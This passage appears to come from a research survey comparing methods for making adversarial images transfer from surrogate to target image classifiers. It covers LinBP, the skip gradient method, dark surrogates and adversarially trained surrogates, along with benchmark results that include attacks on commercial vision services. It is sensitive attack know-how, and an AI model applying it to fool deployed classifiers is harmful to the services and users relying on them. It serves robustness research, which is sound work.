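| Training of the ResNet-18 surrogate | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4 |
| CutMix with its usual labels | 52.0 |
| CutMix with the teacher's labels | 78.3 |

CutMix normally labels a mixed image with only its two source classes, in proportion to their areas. The same images therefore hurt transfer with these labels but improved it with the teacher's labels, which is good evidence that the labels matter. This fits the earlier finding that LinBP depends on an accurate forward pass to identify the right rival classes.

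The teacher in this test was itself a ResNet-18, so a more powerful teacher wasn't necessary. A teacher with a different architecture from the surrogate's sometimes worked better. For example, dark DenseNet-121 surrogates averaged 79.6% with a DenseNet-121 teacher and 90.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher. Yang, Xiao and Yu don't settle which teacher is best, so an attacker would have to try several.

The method requires training a network from scratch, plus one forward pass through the teacher for each image. This takes far more computation than LGV's ten epochs but much less than adversarial training, which Yang, Xiao and Yu put at about 11 times the computation of ordinary training. The method also works in combination with adversarial training. With a slightly robust ResNet-18 as the teacher, the dark surrogate reached 63.1% targeted success against Inception-v3, compared with 46.2% for the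 teacher itself.

### Varying the surrogate without training it

Fine-tuning takes much more computation than the attack that follows it. Ten epochs on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images take about 12 million gradient computations, whereas a 50-step attack on 5,000 images takes 250,000. An attacker who will use the surrogate only once may do better to put that computation into the attack.

Several methods from 2025 avoid this training. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses published pretrained networks, choosing a different selection at each step while keeping the number per step fixed, much like a longitudinal ensemble of ghost networks. The paper reports that transfer on ImageNet improves as the variety across steps grows, without extra computation per step. LGV uses the same schedule, but all its networks come from one training run.

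The random parameter removal described earlier also varies the weights without training them. Su and colleagues report that it improved more than the competing methods when they increased the computation spent on each image. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) searches for flatness with respect to the adversarial image instead of the weights, looking for perturbations that lie in flat regions of the loss for several surrogates at once.

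The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues still covers fine-tuning a surrogate to agree with a second network. This resembles using soft labels, but it starts from an already trained network and so avoids the full training run that a dark surrogate needs.

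## The methods measured under the same conditions

Success rates are rarely comparable across papers on transfer attacks. The table gives six results for the skip gradient method, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. The last comes from TA-Bench, a benchmark that Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*.

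| Source | Base attack | ε | Steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LGV* | I-FGSM | 4/255 | 50 | 10.7 |
| Wang, Tong and He | PGD | 8/255 | 10 | 23.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | PGD | 16/255 | 10 | 36.7 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 10 | 45.9 |
| Wang, Tong and He | PGD | 16/255 | 10 | 49.6 |
| TA-Bench | Five techniques combined | 8/255 | 100 | 92.1 |

### Why the figures differ

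The perturbation budget can matter as much as the method. In Wang, Tong and He's tests, doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 raised plain PGD's average success rate from 17.6% to 35.0%. Their Backward Propagation Attack, which replaces the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling, reached 37.1% at 8/255.

Two success rates in the table differ by 13 points although their set-ups were nearly identical. Wu and colleagues used ten steps of PGD with ε = 16/255 and a decay factor of 0.5, as did Wang, Tong and He. Wang, Tong and He got the higher rate even though they used only images that every target classified correctly, which should have lowered it. The choice of images therefore can't explain the gap, but different published weights or image resizing might. The gain from the decay was almost the same in both papers, at 13.9 and 13.2 points, so gains measured within a paper are safer to compare across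 papers than success rates.

Gains also depend on the number of attack steps, which affects methods differently. Guo and colleagues ran LinBP, which ignores the ReLU masks of later layers in the backward pass, for 300 steps, while most other papers stop at ten. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that some momentum-type attacks get worse with more steps. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps instead of reporting it at a single step count.

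Several details outside the attack also change the result. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their inputs, but many papers feed the adversarial image straight into the target. When TA-Bench restored each target's own preprocessing, the average success rate of I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store, and advise saving the images before testing them. They also recommend torchvision's newer ResNet weights, which are more robust than the old ones.

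Competing methods often get unequal amounts of computation or tuning. TA-Bench found that the variance correction in VMI-FGSM did worse than averaging the same number of gradients from noisy copies of the image. Among attacks that transform the image, Zhao and colleagues found that diverse input, one of the earliest, beat all its successors once every attack used the same number of copies. Wang, Tong and He ran the skip gradient method on ResNet-50 with a decay factor of 0.5, although Wu and colleagues had found 0.2 best for ResNets, so the comparison below probably understates how well that method performs.

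### Four modifications on ResNet-50

Wang, Tong and He tested four modifications of ResNet-50 in combination with five base attacks, using 5,000 images, ε = 8/255 and ten steps. The targets were six ordinary convolutional networks and three with ensemble adversarial training. The table shows averages of their results. The spectrum attack randomly alters the image's frequencies before each gradient computation.

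| Base attack | Unmodified | Ghost networks | Skip gradient method | LinBP | Backward Propagation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6 | 19.5 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.9 | 29.8 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 47.0 |
| Intermediate-level attack | 30.5 | 31.5 | 36.2 | 38.1 | 47.3 |
| Spectrum attack | 33.3 | 33.3 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 45.2 | 53.5 |

The ranking of the three older methods depends on the base attack. With PGD, LinBP is three points ahead of the skip gradient method and almost ten ahead of ghost networks, which randomly perturb the surrogate at each step. With VMI-FGSM, the skip gradient method leads and LinBP comes last. VMI-FGSM already averages the gradient over nearby images, in which different ReLUs are active, so it may provide part of LinBP's benefit.

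Gains generally shrink as the base attack improves. When the base attack changes from PGD to VMI-FGSM, the gain from LinBP falls from 11.7 points to 4.0, and the gain from the Backward Propagation Attack falls from 19.5 to 12.3. The gain from the skip gradient method falls less, from 8.7 to 7.3, and the gain from ghost networks rises from 1.9 to 4.7. VMI-FGSM computes many gradients per step, and if each comes from a new ghost, the attack gets the averaging that Li, Bai and colleagues found useful.

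The ghost network results are much weaker than in the original paper. With the same surrogate, budget and number of steps, Li, Bai and colleagues reported a gain of about seven points with I-FGSM, while the gain with PGD here is less than two. The targets differ somewhat, and the implementations may too.

The Backward Propagation Attack performs best with every base attack, but its inventors ran these tests and tuned it on the target models. Its lead over the next best method ranges from more than 11 points with MI-FGSM to about two with the spectrum attack. On VGG-19, where the skip gradient method doesn't apply, it raised PGD's average from 14.1% to 29.3%, while LinBP reached 15.0% and ghost networks 14.2%.

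Wang, Tong and He also attacked six other defences, including a denoiser and JPEG compression. PGD from ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 8.6% without modification, about 12% with either LinBP or the skip gradient method, and 17.0% with the Backward Propagation Attack.

### Stronger base attacks in TA-Bench

TA-Bench tests whether a surrogate modification still helps an attacker who already has a good base attack. It uses ten networks, including older and newer convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, and each serves as a surrogate against the other nine. The attacks run for 100 steps with ε = 8/255 on 5,000 images that all the networks classify correctly. The figures here are success rates, converted from the targets' remaining accuracy, which the benchmark reports.

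Li, Guo and colleagues searched for the best combination of existing techniques. The one they found adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses look-ahead momentum. It makes one altered copy of the image per step, so it computes no more gradients than I-FGSM. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for ResNet-50 surrogates. Distribution-relevant fine-tuning retrains the surrogate so that its gradient pushes an image away from others typical of the image's class.

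| ResNet-50 surrogate | I-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| Skip gradient method | 27.4 | 68.0 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 |
| Bayesian surrogate | 36.6 | 72.9 |
| Distribution-relevant fine-tuning | 51.5 | 48.9 |
| Slightly robust surrogate (RFA) | 52.5 | 57.0 |

The combined attack on the unmodified network succeeds more often than I-FGSM does with any of the modifications. The skip gradient method more than doubles I-FGSM's success rate but adds less than four percentage points to the combined attack's. With the combined attack, the two surrogates that help I-FGSM most do worse than an unmodified ResNet-50. Their training may already give them the smoother gradients that the image transformations provide, while removing features that ordinary targets use. This seems to conflict with the large gains that Springer and colleagues found from slightly robust surrogates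 with momentum and random resizing, but they ran targeted attacks with twice the budget.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP raised I-FGSM's success rate to 24.2%, but it did poorly with the combined attack. When the test limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length, LinBP lowered success from 56.9% to 51.4%. Under the max-norm budget, it made no difference on VGG-19 and lowered success from 47.0% to 9.9% on EfficientNetV2-M, a newer convolutional network. But on ConvNeXt-B, which borrows some design ideas from transformers, it raised success from 66.4% to 81.2%, close to the best result in the benchmark.

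Some methods improve a stronger attack more than a weaker one. The skip gradient method added 4.3 points to I-FGSM on Swin-B, a vision transformer, and 21 points to the combined attack. On DeiT-B, Pay No Attention, which discards the gradient through the attention map, added 3.1 points to I-FGSM and 16.8 to the combined attack. The gains on I-FGSM are probably smaller because it transfers so badly from these surrogates, with success rates of 5% and 10%, that a better gradient helps little.

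TA-Bench reproduces the original gains on ResNet-50 with a weak base attack, but mostly not with a strong one. It tuned every method on 500 separate images, which is fairer than leaving competitors at their default settings. It isn't fully independent, because its four authors also proposed the Bayesian surrogate, which performs best among the retrained networks, and three of them proposed LinBP. Their result for LinBP is more credible because it goes against their own method.

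Zhao and colleagues evaluated 23 attacks against 11 defences. The attacks included the skip gradient method, LinBP, slightly robust surrogates and dark surrogates trained on soft labels, none of which they helped invent. They conclude that the best attack depends on the defence, and that attacks with the same max-norm limit differ greatly in how visible their changes are. Almost all the transfer attacks produced more noticeable changes than plain PGD, so attacks may gain some of their transfer by making the perturbation more visible.

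### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested more surrogate modifications than anyone else, using 1,000 images, ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The base attack is MI-FGSM unless a method replaces it. The targets are ordinary convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The defences are adversarial training, three methods that clean the image with a denoiser (HGD), a purifying network (NRP) or a diffusion model (DiffPure), and randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies.

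The benchmark's averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. The averages below exclude it, so the convolutional column covers VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Ghost networks | 66.5 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Skip gradient method | 64.9 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| LinBP | 72.1 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
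| Intrinsic adversarial attack | 70.5 | 33.1 | 36.2 |
| Dark surrogate | 88.1 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| LGV | 91.2 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Fine-tuned to agree with a second network | 90.6 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
| Backward Propagation Attack | 92.1 | 58.0 | 51.9 |
| *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* | 91.8 | 62.7 | 54.4 |
| Bayesian surrogate | 98.6 | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Weights tuned during the attack | 89.5 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
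| Distribution-relevant fine-tuning | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

Every modification improves on the unmodified surrogate in all three columns. LinBP and the skip gradient method have almost equal overall averages in the benchmark (46.6% and 46.5%), but LinBP is better against convolutional networks and the skip gradient method is better against transformers. Distribution-relevant fine-tuning leads against transformers and defences by a wide margin, and the Bayesian surrogate leads against convolutional networks. The best method that doesn't change the surrogate's weights is *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, which randomises the decay on skip connections and resizes the image.

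The rows for ghost networks, LGV and the Bayesian surrogate come from the benchmark's comparison of ensembles. According to its caption, those attacks used four networks, including Inception-v3. But the ghost attack fooled Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time, far too low for a network it was attacking directly, so it probably used ResNet-50 alone. If LGV or the Bayesian surrogate used all four networks, their results in the convolutional column would be inflated. The ghost attack's 9.9% against Swin may also be an error, since its other results against transformers are all at least as good as the unmodified surrogate's.

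An ordinary ensemble of the four convolutional networks averaged 54.4% against transformers and 50.4% against defences. The Backward Propagation Attack did slightly better with ResNet-50 alone. An attacker could modify all four networks, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

The average success rates against defences combine very different results. The Backward Propagation Attack raised the average by 20 points over the unmodified surrogate, but more than half of this gain came from the denoiser, where success rose from 17.9% to 76.3%. Against the adversarially trained network, success rose only from 40.6% to 43.9%. Distribution-relevant fine-tuning reached 70.8% against that network, and no other modification of ResNet-50 exceeded 51%.

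Its lead may not hold with stronger base attacks. In TA-Bench, the same method fell below an unmodified ResNet-50 when combined with input transformations, although that test had half the budget and no defended targets. The 2026 benchmark can't settle this because it doesn't combine attacks from different categories. One input transformation, used with an unmodified ResNet-50, averaged 91.2% over all 13 models, higher than every surrogate modification. Wang, Ge and colleagues caution against such comparisons because an attacker can use both kinds of method together.

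For methods that need a transformer, the benchmark uses ViT as the surrogate. Their convolutional average includes ResNet-50, and their transformer average leaves out ViT.

| Method on ViT | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 58.3 | 59.6 | 37.9 |
| Virtual Dense Connection | 63.9 | 68.7 | 41.8 |
| Token Gradient Regularization | 68.9 | 68.5 | 44.3 |
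| Random weighting and momentum tokens (Ren and colleagues) | 73.1 | 64.2 | 44.5 |
| Adaptive token tuning (Ming et al.) | 70.1 | 75.0 | 45.0 |
| Randomised attention with robust tokens (Liu and colleagues) | 84.3 | 85.8 | 57.7 |

Liu and colleagues' attack is clearly the strongest. Ren and colleagues reported a lead of about seven points over Token Gradient Regularization on both convolutional and transformer targets, with ViT-B as the surrogate. In the benchmark, that lead is smaller on convolutional networks, and Token Gradient Regularization is ahead on transformers. The benchmark has no result for MI-FGSM on an unmodified ViT, so it ranks these methods but doesn't show how much any of them improves on that baseline.

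The benchmark's first author also invented the Backward Propagation Attack, so that method still lacks a fully independent test. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, though, because several other methods outperform it in the benchmark.

### Summary of the methods

Unless otherwise noted, the last column covers tests by people other than a method's inventors. Gains are in percentage points for untargeted attacks.

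| Method | What it changes | Extra computation | Suitable surrogates | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost networks | Forward pass, at random | Almost none | Most networks; one version needs skip connections | Anything from no gain to a gain of 17 on convolutional targets; conflicting targeted results |
| Skip gradient method | Gradient through residual modules | One multiplication per module | Networks with skip connections or parallel branches | Gains in every benchmark here, but under 4 on ResNet-50 with a strong base attack |
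| LinBP | Derivative of later ReLUs | A rescaling factor per residual block | Mainly ReLU networks | Gains with simple attacks; with a strong one, results range from a large loss to a large gain (TA-Bench, shared authors) |
| Softplus derivative | Derivative of ReLU | Almost none | ReLU networks | A gain of 14 on ResNet-50 with I-FGSM in TA-Bench; a small loss with the combined attack under an $\ell_2$ budget |
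| Backward Propagation Attack | Derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling | Almost none | Networks with those layers | Large gains in the 2026 benchmark, which shares its first author |
| Path search | A separate gradient factor for each module | About 20 attacks on 1,000 images, once per surrogate | Convolutional networks | None in these benchmarks |
| Pay No Attention | Gradient through attention maps | None | Vision transformers | Gains of 3 to 17 on DeiT-B in TA-Bench |
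| Token Gradient Regularization | Size and extremes of token gradients | Almost none | Vision transformers | Ahead of Pay No Attention in the 2026 benchmark |
| Random weighting and momentum tokens | Attention maps and module outputs | Almost none | Vision transformers | About level with Token Gradient Regularization |
| Random parameter removal | Weights, at random during the attack | Several gradients per step | Tested mainly on ResNet-50 | None in these benchmarks |
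| Slightly robust surrogate | Weights, by mild adversarial training | Several times ordinary training, unless someone has published the network | Works best with ResNet-50 | Gain of 40 with I-FGSM in TA-Bench; loss of 7 with the combined attack |
| LGV | Weights, by training at a high learning rate | Ten epochs and 40 stored copies | Tested mainly on ResNet-50 | Gains of 13 with I-FGSM and 4 with the combined attack in TA-Bench |
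| Bayesian surrogate | Weights, by fine-tuning and sampling | Ten epochs with two gradients per update | Tested mainly on ResNets | Among the leaders in the 2026 benchmark; also strong in TA-Bench, by the same authors |
| Lipschitz regularisation | Weights, by penalising input gradients | Ten epochs with extra gradients | Tested on ResNet-50 and DenseNet | None in these benchmarks |
| Dark surrogate | Weights, by training on soft labels | A full training run | Any trainable classifier | Gains of 39 on convolutional networks and 23 on transformers in the 2026 benchmark |

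## Which surrogate properties predict transfer

Benchmarks show which surrogates transferred well, but an attacker has to choose a surrogate before seeing any results on the target. Researchers have proposed five predictors: accuracy on clean images, architectural similarity to the target, model complexity, smoothness, and gradient similarity. An attacker can measure accuracy and smoothness on their own network, but measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients.

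### Several properties measured at once

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained one architecture per dataset in many different ways and compared the resulting networks as surrogates. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured smoothness as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over many images, where lower values mean a smoother network. They measured gradient similarity as the cosine between the surrogate's and target's input gradients, averaged over clean images.

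The table gives the correlation between each property and the success of PGD attacks, averaged over four targets. The last row gives the share of the variation in success that smoothness and similarity explain together.

| Property of the surrogate | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | ImageNette, ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
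| Attack success on the surrogate itself | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Smoothness | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Smoothness and similarity together | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Gradient similarity is the best single predictor in every column but one. As ε grows, smoothness matters more and, on CIFAR-10, similarity matters less. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that similarity describes the gradients at the clean image, and a larger budget lets the attack move further from that image.

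Each dataset had only one surrogate architecture, so these correlations cover differences in training but not in design. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also kept their surrogates reasonably accurate, which would hide any effect of poor accuracy.

### Clean accuracy

Among accurate networks, the most accurate can be very poor surrogates. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 96.1% at its strongest setting, but lowered average transfer success at ε = 8/255 from 81.1% to 33.5%. A surrogate trained with a penalty on its input gradients was only 92.8% accurate, but the adversarial images made with it transferred 95.0% of the time.

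A related claim is that a surrogate transfers better if the gap between its training and test accuracy is small. In support, Wang and Farnia (2022) showed that limiting the size of a network's weight matrices narrowed the gap and improved transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that this limit also makes the network smoother. In their tests, the strong augmentations gave the smallest gaps but the worst transfer.

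Guo and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of accuracy when they compared LinBP, which skips some ReLUs only in the backward pass, with a network that also removes them from the forward pass. Keeping the accurate forward pass improved transfer by 15 to 28 points. Accuracy therefore matters when a surrogate is bad at its task, but it doesn't help an attacker choose between good classifiers.

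### Architectural likeness

Researchers have no agreed measure of how similar two networks are, so they usually group networks by family. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that adversarial images made on ViT-B fooled ConViT-B and TNT-S more often than Visformer-S. They attribute this to Visformer-S's convolutional layers, which make it less similar to ViT-B. But some targets are easier to fool than others, so attacking each target from several surrogates is more informative. The table shows their PGD results for this comparison at ε = 16/255, in per cent.

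| Target | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 54.5 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 13.7 | 29.6 | 7.6 |
| ConViT-B | 2.8 | 2.1 | 17.1 |
| TNT-S | 13.3 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Visformer-S | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

ResNet-50 is a better surrogate than Inception-v3 for every target except Inception-v4, where Inception-v3 does twice as well. ViT-B does best against ConViT-B and TNT-S but not against Visformer-S, which behaves more like a convolutional network. Similarity between surrogate and target clearly helps transfer, even after allowing for differences between targets.

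Comparisons between network families don't isolate architecture, though, because the networks also differ in training. Vision transformers are usually pre-trained on a larger dataset and then trained on heavily augmented images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared a standard ViT-B/16 with one trained from scratch using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the training loss low at the worst nearby weights. At ε = 16/255, PGD attacks on six convolutional targets succeeded 38.9% of the time on average with the standard version as surrogate and 60.6% with the SAM version, although the SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%). Part of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks may therefore come from how transformers are trained. The two versions also differ in pre-training and augmentation, so the test can't show which change mattered.

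### Model complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) argued in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that attacks transfer worse from complex surrogates, by which they mean surrogates with irregular loss surfaces that have many local peaks. An attack on such a surface tends to stop at a peak that another network lacks, even if that network is the same kind of classifier trained on different data. On a simpler surrogate, the attack is more likely to find a broad peak that both models share.

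They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using classifiers that ranged from logistic regression to convolutional networks. They varied complexity within one kind of model by adjusting settings such as regularisation strength. Attacks from less complex surrogates usually transferred better, but the models were small by current standards, and regularisation also changes which features a model uses.

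Depth and parameter count are poor substitutes for this measure. They don't explain why ResNet-34 was a better surrogate than ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 in Wu and colleagues' tests of the skip gradient method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that complexity is closely related to smoothness, since a smooth surface has fewer and wider peaks. If so, Demontis and colleagues' conclusion doesn't always hold, because the smoothest surrogates in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests were not always the best.

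### A linear estimate and a formal bound

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that control transfer: the size of the target's input gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's, and the variability of the surrogate's loss surface. The role of the first two follows from treating the loss as linear. A step of $\ell_2$ length ε along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ changes the target's loss by about

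$$\varepsilon \, \lVert g_t \rVert_2 \, \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient. A direct attack has a cosine of 1. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. By this estimate, a transfer attack does as much damage as a direct attack about one-seventh as long.

That can be enough, because very small direct attacks fool ordinary networks. In the same study, PGD images made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time at ε = 8/255. A cosine of 0.141 is also well above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

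The linear estimate holds only near the clean image. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, add smoothness and derive a lower bound on transfer. They call a network β-smooth if its loss gradients at any two images differ by at most β times the distance between the images. With β = 0, the loss is linear. For a targeted attack with chosen class $y_t$, they assume the following:

- The surrogate $F$ and the target $G$ are both β-smooth.
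- The perturbation δ has $\ell_2$ length at most ε, and the attack succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
- The two networks misclassify clean images at rates $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$.
- $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients for any image and any label.

A transfer counts if both networks classify the clean image correctly and both give the chosen label to the altered one. The probability of this is at least

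$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G + \varepsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

The constants compare how far the loss must fall with the length of the gradient:

$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_y J_F(x+\delta, y) - J_F(x, y_t) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert \nabla_x J_F(x, y_t) \rVert_2}$$

and $c_G$ is the same expression for the target, with a minimum over images in place of the maximum and a minus sign before $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. The proof approximates each loss by its gradient at the clean image, with the β term covering the error, and then uses the cosine to pass from one network's gradient to the other's. The bound rises as the gradients become more similar and falls as β grows.

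The bound gives the right directions but no useful numbers. Yang, Li and colleagues say that $c_G$ is small. If $c_F$ is small too, α is 0.05 and both error rates are 5%, the bound is about

$$0.95 - 0.10 - 1.05 - 0.95\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

The bound is −0.20 even if the gradients always point the same way, and −1.45 with the measured cosine of 0.141. A probability can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. When surrogate and target are the same network, the bound can't rise above zero whatever numbers are chosen, even though every successful attack on a correctly classified image then transfers. This is because $c_F$ is a maximum and $c_G$ a minimum, so $c_F$ is at least as large as $c_G$ in that case.

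Yang, Li and colleagues used the theory to train ensembles in which adversarial images don't transfer between members. They show that gradients at right angles aren't enough, because two jagged decision boundaries can run close together while their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. The networks must also be smooth. Smoothness can therefore help or hinder transfer, because it preserves the relationship between the two networks' gradients at the clean image as the attack moves away, whether or not those gradients agree.

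### Why a little robustness helps

As the adversarial training budget grows, transfer first rises and then falls. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's.

The gain in smoothness follows from the training objective, which adds to the ordinary loss the amount by which the worst perturbation raises it. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and this rise is approximately

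$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\rho^2$$

where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and ρ is the training budget. The training therefore penalises curvature, and more strongly as ρ grows. Real images rarely sit exactly at a minimum, so the penalty on gradient length applies as well.

Their measurements on both datasets fit this account. Curvature dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, and raising the budget further mostly reduces similarity. The best budget varied with the dataset and with ε.

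The pattern also appeared on commercial image services. Untargeted attacks generated on ImageNette surrogates at ε = 16/255 succeeded against Alibaba's service 52.2% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 82.6% with one adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, and 60.0% with one trained at a budget of 5. On Amazon's service, the rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0%. An earlier large study of such services by Mao and colleagues found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer.

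Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose that adversarial training reduces similarity because it changes the data the network learns from. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and many adversarial images fall outside that part. A network trained on adversarial images would therefore have gradients unlike those of a target trained on natural images. Springer and colleagues' account, in which robust networks stop using features that ordinary networks rely on, could describe the same process.

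### Data augmentation

If a shift in the training data reduces similarity, data augmentation should reduce it too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing at five strengths each. Cutout blanks out part of the image, and label smoothing moves some of the label's probability from the true class to all the others equally. The table gives the average PGD success rate (%) over four targets at ε = 8/255.

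| Training | CIFAR-10, weakest | CIFAR-10, strongest | ImageNette, weakest | ImageNette, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 81.1 | 81.1 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Cutout | 80.3 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| Label smoothing | 50.4 | 52.9 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 33.5 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| CutMix | 48.1 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 7.9 |

Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix greatly reduced gradient similarity on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Cutout, which leaves the labels alone, reduced it only slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNette. Transfer followed the same pattern, so altering the labels seems to harm it more than altering the images does.

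But the hypothesis is too broad. Yang, Xiao and Yu also trained their dark surrogates on CutMix images, with labels from another network, and these surrogates transferred better than ordinary ones. The kind of change to the training data must matter as well as the amount.

### Training for smoothness without changing the data

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also trained surrogates on unaltered data with four penalties meant to make the network smoother. Two limit derivatives with respect to the image, either the length of the loss gradient or the size of the Jacobian (the derivatives of the network's outputs). The other two act on the weights. One penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, and the other is SAM, whose objective Li, Guo and colleagues used to fine-tune their Bayesian surrogate.

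The table gives the average PGD success rate (%) over four targets. The similarity column gives the average cosine between a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16.

| Training of the surrogate | Similarity to VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | ImageNette, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 55.2 | 27.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 59.5 | 67.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 74.2 | 69.8 |
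| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.6 | 31.4 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 75.9 | 52.1 |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 81.0 | 77.3 |

The input penalties produced the smoothest networks, while SAM increased similarity the most. Neither property alone determined the ranking. Although its networks were less smooth, SAM beat the input-gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, but it lost 21 of 24 on ImageNette. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the idea that the least complex surrogate is always the best.

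Combining SAM with an input penalty was meant to provide both properties. With the Jacobian penalty, the combination beat each method alone on both datasets. With the input-gradient penalty, it had the best average on ImageNette, but on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than SAM alone and had lower similarity. On Alibaba's service, SAM with the input-gradient penalty reached 93.4%, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary surrogate.

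These surrogates gained less from LGV, which collects weights while training at a high learning rate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, a single SAM surrogate had an average attack success rate of 76.0%. Collecting weights during further ordinary training lowered the rate to 70.4%, while collecting them during further SAM training raised it to 80.6%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that where the weights lie matters more than how widely they spread.

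A black-box attacker still can't measure similarity to the target. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing one's own surrogates with each other, because angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. This gives little assurance at the angles they measured. For example, if one surrogate's gradient is about 82° from the target's (a cosine of 0.141) and 60° from a second surrogate's, the second surrogate's gradient could be anywhere from 22° to 142° from the target's. Their stronger evidence is that the gradients of surrogates trained with SAM were closer than those of ordinarily trained surrogates to the gradients of networks trained in many different ways.

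### Changing one property at a time

Few experiments separate smoothness from similarity, but some pairs of results in this study nearly do. The input-gradient penalty made ResNet-18 much smoother and barely changed its similarity to VGG-16 (0.141 without the penalty, 0.139 with it). The attack success rate against VGG-16 rose from 42.3% to 55.6% at ε = 4/255 and from 71.4% to 93.2% at ε = 8/255. This is good evidence that smoothness improves transfer by itself.

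Label smoothing made the surrogate smoother but reduced its similarity to VGG-16 to 0.047. Attack success against VGG-16 at ε = 8/255 fell from 71.4% to about 45%, so the lost similarity hurt transfer more than the added smoothness helped.

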